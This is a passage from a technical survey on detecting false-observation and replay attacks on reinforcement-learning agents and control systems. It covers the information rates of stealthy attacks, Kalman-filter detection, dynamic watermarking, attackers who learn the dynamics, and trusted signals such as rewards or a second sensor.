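Whether the slow attack is a serious threat depends on how harm accumulates. In the general version by Ramtin and colleagues, the harm per step is $D^\rho$ with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the largest total is of order $\gamma^{1-\rho}$. The total shift corresponds to $\rho=\frac12$. If the harm per step were proportional to $D$, the total would grow only as $\ln(\gamma D)$, and the attacker would gain nothing by weakening the attack. A meter that undercharges slightly at every reading fits the first case, but a car that misses a pedestrian doesn't, because a tiny shift in its readings would not make it miss one.

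The theory also assumes that readings are independent and that the attacker knows $\gamma$ and then keeps to one law. It favours the victim by assuming that the victim knows both laws exactly, even though for the 11% attack they differ by only one extra flip per hundred steps.

### False readings that a filter absorbs

In 2026, Zhou and Hu extended the theory to linear systems in which the agent sees only noisy readings and estimates the state with a Kalman filter. Their attacker can push the system itself, add a false signal to the readings, or both. They measure stealth by the expected log-likelihood ratio of the filter's prediction errors over a fixed period.

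An attack adds a systematic shift to these errors, equal to the false signal plus the visible effect of the gap between the agent's estimate and the estimate that someone who knew about the attack would make. Evidence of the attack accumulates at a rate of half the square of this sum, with the sum measured in units of the sensor noise. If the two parts cancel at every moment, the attack leaves no evidence.

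For systems with constant dynamics and attacks fixed in advance, Zhou and Hu find that an attack that pushes on the system may leave the prediction errors unchanged, but one that only adds a false signal to the readings always changes them. Perfect illusory attacks, which also change only the observations, can still exist because the attacker of Franzmeyer and colleagues sees the true state and replaces the readings altogether, while Zhou and Hu's attacker adds a signal, chosen beforehand, to genuine readings.

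How long an attacker can avoid detection also depends on the type of detector. A classical chi-squared test adds up the squared prediction errors over a window. Zhou and Hu note that when readings arrive continuously, this test responds only to the variance of the errors, which their attacks do not change. The likelihood ratio responds to the systematic part of the errors.

Even so, the total evidence can be too small for any test. Imagine a robot that drifts at random along a line, with a variance of 1 per second, and a position sensor with noise of the same intensity. The filter has settled when an attacker adds a constant offset $b$ to the sensor. At first the readings look surprising. The filter then concludes that the robot has moved, and the systematic part of its errors shrinks as $b\,e^{-t}$. By the formula of Zhou and Hu, the evidence over all time is

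$$\frac12\int_0^\infty b^2e^{-2t}\,dt=\frac{b^2}{4}\ \text{nats}.$$

An offset of 2 produces one nat of information in total, so the information rate is zero even though the attack never stops. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the best possible test detects the attack only 18% of the time, however long it runs, and the robot's estimate of its position stays wrong by 2 units.

The offset can go undetected because the robot could really have drifted to the false position. If a spring pulled the robot back towards a known point, the readings would keep differing from the filter's predictions. The evidence would then grow at a constant rate, and the victim would eventually detect even a small offset.

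## Random probing actions and trusted signals

A victim can affect an attack's information rate by acting in ways that make false readings easier to expose, or by adding a source of information that the attacker cannot alter.

### Replay attacks

In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and later plays them back to the victim. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention attackers who fed pre-recorded input to surveillance cameras and, in the case of Stuxnet, to an industrial control panel.

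The recorded readings come from a real run, so they follow the clean model exactly. If the victim's policy is a fixed function of its recent readings, it also repeats its earlier actions, and the full sequence of readings and actions matches a genuine one. Only the switch from live to recorded readings might look wrong, and the attacker can reduce that risk by waiting until the live state matches the start of the recording.

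A victim that keeps its own log can detect a plain replay, because readings are unlikely to repeat exactly by chance. Suppose the log holds 10,000 readings from the door sensor, which flips 10% of the time. The victim treats "the readings copy the log from position $j$" as a separate attack for each $j$ and averages the likelihood ratios. For the correct position, the log likelihood ratio grows by 0.325 nats per reading on average. Averaging divides that position's ratio by 10,000, which subtracts 9.2 nats from its log, so the average reaches 100 after about 43 readings. The attacker can evade this test by using a recording from another machine of the same type or by inventing new readings.

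*Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* (Rani, 2023) describes a statistical-duplicate attack, in which the attacker knows the system's dynamics perfectly and simulates false runs of any length with the same statistics as real ones.

If the victim acts partly at random, neither attacker knows what it will do next. Suppose pushing the door makes the reading flip 90% of the time instead of 10%. If the victim pushes rarely and at secret, random moments, a recording still flips only about 10% of the time after a push. Each push yields about 1.76 nats of evidence on average, and three are usually enough for a likelihood ratio of 100. If the victim pushed on a fixed schedule, the attacker could align the recording with the pushes.

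### Watermarks in linear systems

Private random variation of this kind is called a watermark. Mo and Sinopoli introduced it for linear control systems in *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009). Their controller adds independent Gaussian noise to every command and applies a chi-squared test to the prediction errors of a Kalman filter. The idea is easiest to see when the sensor reports the state itself. Let the true state follow

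$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,(g_t+e_t)+w_{t+1},$$

where $g_t$ is the ordinary command, $e_t$ the secret noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$, and $w_{t+1}$ the environment's own noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The victim receives a reported state $z_t$, computes $g_t$ from it, and checks the prediction error

$$r_{t+1}=z_{t+1}-a\,z_t-b\,(g_t+e_t).$$

In a clean run, this error is $w_{t+1}$. A replay contains the response to the old secret noise and lacks the response to the new noise, so the variance of the error rises to $\sigma_w^2+2b^2\sigma_e^2$.

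Satchidanandan and Kumar's dynamic watermarking (2017) also checks whether the prediction errors are correlated with the secret noise. They are uncorrelated in a clean run but negatively correlated during a replay, because the victim keeps subtracting the expected response to the noise from observations that don't contain it.

This second check makes detection much faster. Suppose the watermark raises the variance of the state by 10%, which happens when $b^2\sigma_e^2=0.1\,\sigma_w^2$. Against a replay, a test that uses only the size of the errors gains 0.0088 nats per step, while a joint test that also uses the secret noise gains 0.052. With a CUSUM threshold of 9.2 nats, the joint test cuts the detection delay from about 1,040 steps to about 180. If the watermark adds only 1% to the variance, the joint test needs about 1,800 steps.

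Satchidanandan and Kumar's main result also covers attackers who see the true state. The prediction error is $r_{t+1}=v_{t+1}+w_{t+1}$, where $v_{t+1}$ is the attacker's distortion. The attacker can compute the sum $b\,e_t+w_{t+1}$ from the true state, but not how it splits into secret noise and natural noise. Its best estimate of each part is a fixed fraction of the sum, so a distortion that is uncorrelated with $e_t$ is also uncorrelated with $w_{t+1}$. The average of $r^2$ then equals the average of $v^2$ plus $\sigma_w^2$, so an attack that passes both checks in the long run must have an average $v^2$ of zero.

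The result does not bound the time to detection, and it does not rule out distortions that are brief or become ever rarer. Their effect depends on the system. The gap $d_t=z_t-x_t$ between the reported and true states follows $d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+v_{t+1}$. If $|a|<1$, a single false offset shrinks toward zero. If $a=1$, as for the robot that drifts along a line, the offset is permanent, and if $|a|>1$ it grows.

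### A watermark for Markov decision processes

Many agents choose among distinct actions, such as "sleep" and "wake", and cannot add Gaussian noise to them. In *A Dynamic Watermarking Algorithm for Finite Markov Decision Problems*, Tang, Song and Gupta (2021) have the victim randomise its choice of action instead.

1. At each step, follow the ordinary policy with probability $1-\eta$, and otherwise draw the action from a separate watermark distribution.
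2. Count how often each reported state $l'$ follows each combination of reported state $l$ and chosen action $j$.
3. For every possible start $k$ of the attack that leaves at least $M$ readings, turn the counts $N$ since $k$ into observed frequencies $\hat q$ and compute
$$S_k=\sum_{l,j,l'}N(l,j,l')\,\ln\frac{\hat q(l'\mid l,j)}{p_0(l'\mid l,j)}.$$
4. Raise the alarm when the largest $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

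This CUSUM-type test is a generalized likelihood ratio test for transitions. The attacker may know the policy, the watermark distribution and $\eta$. The victim needs to keep secret only the actions it draws.

Tang and colleagues simulated a power manager for a sensor that is either active or asleep. In performance mode the sensor is active at the next step with probability 0.8, and in eco mode with probability 0.2. The ordinary policy selects performance mode when at most three data packets are waiting and eco mode otherwise. The watermarked policy selects the other mode with probability $\eta$. The attacker simulates a false sensor, guessing the current mode from the published policy.

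Without a watermark, the guess is always right and the false sensor behaves exactly like a real one. With a watermark, the manager occasionally switches to the other mode, and the false sensor usually fails to respond. While few packets are waiting, the false sensor is active with probability $0.8-0.6\eta$ whatever the manager has chosen. Writing $D(x\,\|\,y)$ for the divergence between activity rates $x$ and $y$, the information rate is

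$$I=(1-\eta)\,D(0.8-0.6\eta\,\|\,0.8)+\eta\,D(0.8-0.6\eta\,\|\,0.2).$$

By symmetry, the rate is the same when many packets are waiting. For small $\eta$ it is about $0.83\,\eta$, and nearly all of it comes from the secret switches.

### The price of a watermark

Tang and colleagues prove that the victim's loss grows in proportion to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small. In their simulation, the plotted cost (lower is better) stays roughly between −13.8 and −13.2 as $\eta$ goes from 0 to 0.1. An attack on the unwatermarked system raises the cost to −11.65. The table combines the plotted costs with delays estimated as $h/I$, with their threshold $h=15$.

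| Watermark probability $\eta$ | Information rate (nats per step) | Approximate delay (steps) | Rise in cost, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no detection | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0083 | 1,800 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 370 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.077 | 190 | 0.6 |

In the simulation, the mean delay levelled off once $\eta$ exceeded 0.05. The estimates show a similar pattern, with a reduction of about 1,400 steps when $\eta$ rises from 0.01 to 0.05 but only about 180 when it rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

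The watermark causes the victim a loss at every step but helps only during attacks, so the best $\eta$ depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the watermark causes a loss of $6\eta$ per step, and an attack causes a loss of about 2 per step until the alarm, which comes after roughly $18/\eta$ steps. If an attack starts once in every $N$ steps, the total loss is smallest at $\eta\approx\sqrt{6/N}$. This is 2.4% for one attack per 10,000 steps and 0.24% for one per million.

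The theoretical guarantee against false alarms is weaker than the simulated result. In simulation, the mean time between false alarms was at least 7,500 steps, and it could not have been much longer because the runs ended at 10,000 steps. The theoretical lower bound grows only as $e^{h/4}$ and is less than 50 steps at $h=15$. A victim would have to calibrate the threshold $h$ on clean runs.

### An attacker who sees the actions

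Watermarking fails if the attacker sees each action as the victim takes it and can simulate the clean dynamics. After the victim takes action $a_t$, the attacker draws the next false reading from $p_0(\cdot\mid o_t,a_t)$, the distribution a genuine reading would follow. A secret push on the door then flips the false reading 90% of the time, the same rate as for a genuine reading. Every factor in the trajectory's probability is the same as in the clean model, so the information rate is zero for any watermark.

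Tang and colleagues acknowledge this case and exclude it by assumption. Rani likewise notes that theories of the statistical-duplicate attack assume the attacker cannot observe the control actions, because the attack would otherwise be undetectable. The perfect illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues do use the victim's actions, feeding the latest one into a simulator that started from a false state. Random actions would therefore reduce the victim's return without exposing the attack.

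An attacker can also infer the victim's actions. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the true state before and after each step, which may reveal the action taken. In their example, the sensor often ignores the chosen mode, so the attacker learns little. In a deterministic environment where every action leads to a different state, the attacker can work out the action from the change in state. The watermark therefore works only if natural randomness obscures the actions or the attacker can't see the true state.

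Whether an attacker sees the agent's actions depends on which part of the system the attacker has compromised. An attacker who controls the link in both directions sees them, but one who has tampered with a sensor's cable may never see them.

### Attackers who have to learn the dynamics

Rani and Franceschetti consider an eavesdropping attacker that controls communication in both directions. It responds to the victim's actions with false readings generated from its own estimate of the transition probabilities. A watermark would not help because the attacker sees the actions, but the false readings contain the errors in its estimate.

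These errors limit how long the attacker can stay hidden. If the attacker listens to $N$ genuine readings of the door sensor and copies the observed flip rate, its false readings diverge from genuine ones by about $1/(2N)$ nats per step on average. Even a test that knew the false rate would typically need about $9.2\,N$ steps to reach a likelihood ratio of 100. An attacker that listens for 1,000 readings can therefore deceive the victim for about 9,000 steps.

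Rani and Franceschetti prove that counting transitions is the attacker's best way to minimise the discrepancy between the observations and the victim's learned estimates of future reward. The training the victim needs to detect the attack grows in proportion to the time the attacker spends listening, and no other detection method can improve on proportional growth. They tested this on a random walk over 11 positions. Away from the edges, each move reached the intended position 60% of the time. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of listening time and training time, and a straight line separated the combinations with high and low detection rates, as the theory predicts.

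The constant of proportionality can be very large because it scales with $(1+\delta)^2/(1-\delta)^3$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor, the weight the victim gives to a reward one step later. This expression is about 9 at $\delta=0.4$, the value used in the experiment, and about 3,600 at $\delta=0.9$, so a victim that plans further ahead may need far more training.

The method also covers an attacker that is active in only a share $\nu$ of steps. The average discrepancy is then multiplied by $\nu$, and the victim's own errors must shrink by the same factor. If those errors fall with the square root of training time, a victim facing an attacker active in a tenth of the steps must train about 100 times as long as one facing a constantly active attacker.

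A check based on rewards also misses false observations that leave the rewards unchanged. In the random walk, positions 3 and −3 have the same reward and expected future reward. If an attacker reported one in place of the other, the check would find no discrepancy, but a victim that knew the transition probabilities would notice an impossible jump.

The attacker can only learn about actions that the victim takes while the attacker is listening. Rani and Franceschetti's attacker gives every next state the same probability for any state-action pair it has never seen. In the middle of the random walk, more than half of the positions cannot be reached in one move. A victim that knew the dynamics and tried an action there that was new to the attacker would therefore see an impossible result more than half the time. This suggests that the victim should practise a few actions where nobody can listen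 and then keep them in reserve.

### Signals that the attacker cannot alter

The attacker who sees every action and knows the dynamics can still fail if the victim has a second source of information. Let $y_t$ be a trusted signal that arrives together with the suspect reading $o_t$. The increment for the joint record has two terms:

$$z_t=\ln\frac{p_1(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{p_0(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}+\ln\frac{p_1(y_t\mid o_t,h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{p_0(y_t\mid o_t,h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}.$$

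Here $h_{t-1}$ includes the earlier trusted signals. The second term measures whether the trusted signal fits the suspect reading. Its average under attack is nonnegative, so the signal can't reduce the expected evidence in a record.

Suppose a light sensor near the door shows "bright" when the door is open and "dark" when it is closed, and is right 70% of the time. The attacker replaces the door readings with an independent simulation that flips 10% of the time. The door readings still have exactly the clean distribution, and so do the light readings, because the attacker leaves them unchanged. A test on either signal alone therefore has an information rate of zero.

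The two sensors agree 70% of the time in a clean run and 50% under attack. Each agreement adds $\ln(0.5/0.7)\approx-0.336$ to the log-likelihood ratio and each disagreement adds $\ln(0.5/0.3)\approx0.511$, for an average of 0.087 nats per step under attack. At that rate, the likelihood ratio reaches 100 after about 53 steps. The information rate of the full joint record is slightly higher because disagreements tend to cluster.

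This calculation assumes that the attacker ignores the light sensor. An attacker who can read the sensor, but not alter it, can choose false door readings that are consistent with it. For simplicity, suppose the door is open or closed at random at each step, independently of the past, and the attacker sees both the true state of the door and the light reading. When the two disagree, which is 30% of the time, the attacker reports the state that the light indicates. When they agree, it lies in three out of seven cases. The reported door state then agrees with the light exactly 70% of the time, and their joint distribution is the same as without an attack, although 60% of the door readings are false. If the light sensor is right 95% of the time, the same method allows only 10% false readings. A trusted sensor therefore protects best when it is accurate and the attacker can't read it.

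### Rewards as evidence

A measured reward can serve as a trusted signal. Russo and Proutiere work this out in an appendix for attacks on actions. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the reward's distributions without and with an attack, the information rate becomes

$$I=\mathbb E\big[D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)+D(q_1\,\|\,q_0)\big],$$

averaged over the states and actions that occur under attack. A reward that the victim calculates from the state and the action it meant to take adds nothing to the record. Against false observations, a reward that depends on the true state works like the light sensor.

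The formula treats the reward and the next state as independent, given the current state and the victim's action. This is correct if the attacker always substitutes the same action in the same situation. If the attacker picks substitutes at random, the reward and the next state both depend on the same hidden choice, so they are no longer independent and the formula underestimates the evidence.

For example, suppose the victim's action brings a high reward half the time and, independently, moves it left half the time. The attacker replaces this action with one of two substitutes, chosen by a fair coin toss at each step. Under one substitute, each event independently has probability 0.9, and under the other, 0.1. High rewards and moves to the left still occur half the time each, so both terms of the formula are zero. But the two events both occur or both fail to occur 82% of the time instead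 of 50%. Recording them jointly yields 0.22 nats per step, enough for a likelihood ratio of 100 after about 21 steps.

### Trusted readings on CartPole

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested trusted signals, which they called "reality feedback", in an earlier version of their paper on illusory attacks. In CartPole, the victim saw either the true pole or the true cart, while the attacker controlled the other half of the observation. A victim trained without an attacker gained nothing, with returns of about 10 and 9 out of 500. A victim trained against an attacker reached 182 with the true pole and 16 with the true cart. The trusted signal therefore helped only when it was relevant to the task and the victim had learned to rely on it.

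The experiment measured returns rather than alarms, and the order may be reversed for detection, with a true view of the cart more useful than a true view of the pole. In the simulator's equations, the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or speed. An attacker could therefore shift the cart's reported position and keep all later reports consistent with the shift, and a true view of the pole would never contradict them. The cart's acceleration does depend on the pole, so a true view of the cart would contradict false reports about the pole. The pole's effect on the cart is small because the pole is much lighter. A victim with the exact equations could notice the mismatch within a few steps, while one with a learned model might have to accumulate many small errors first.
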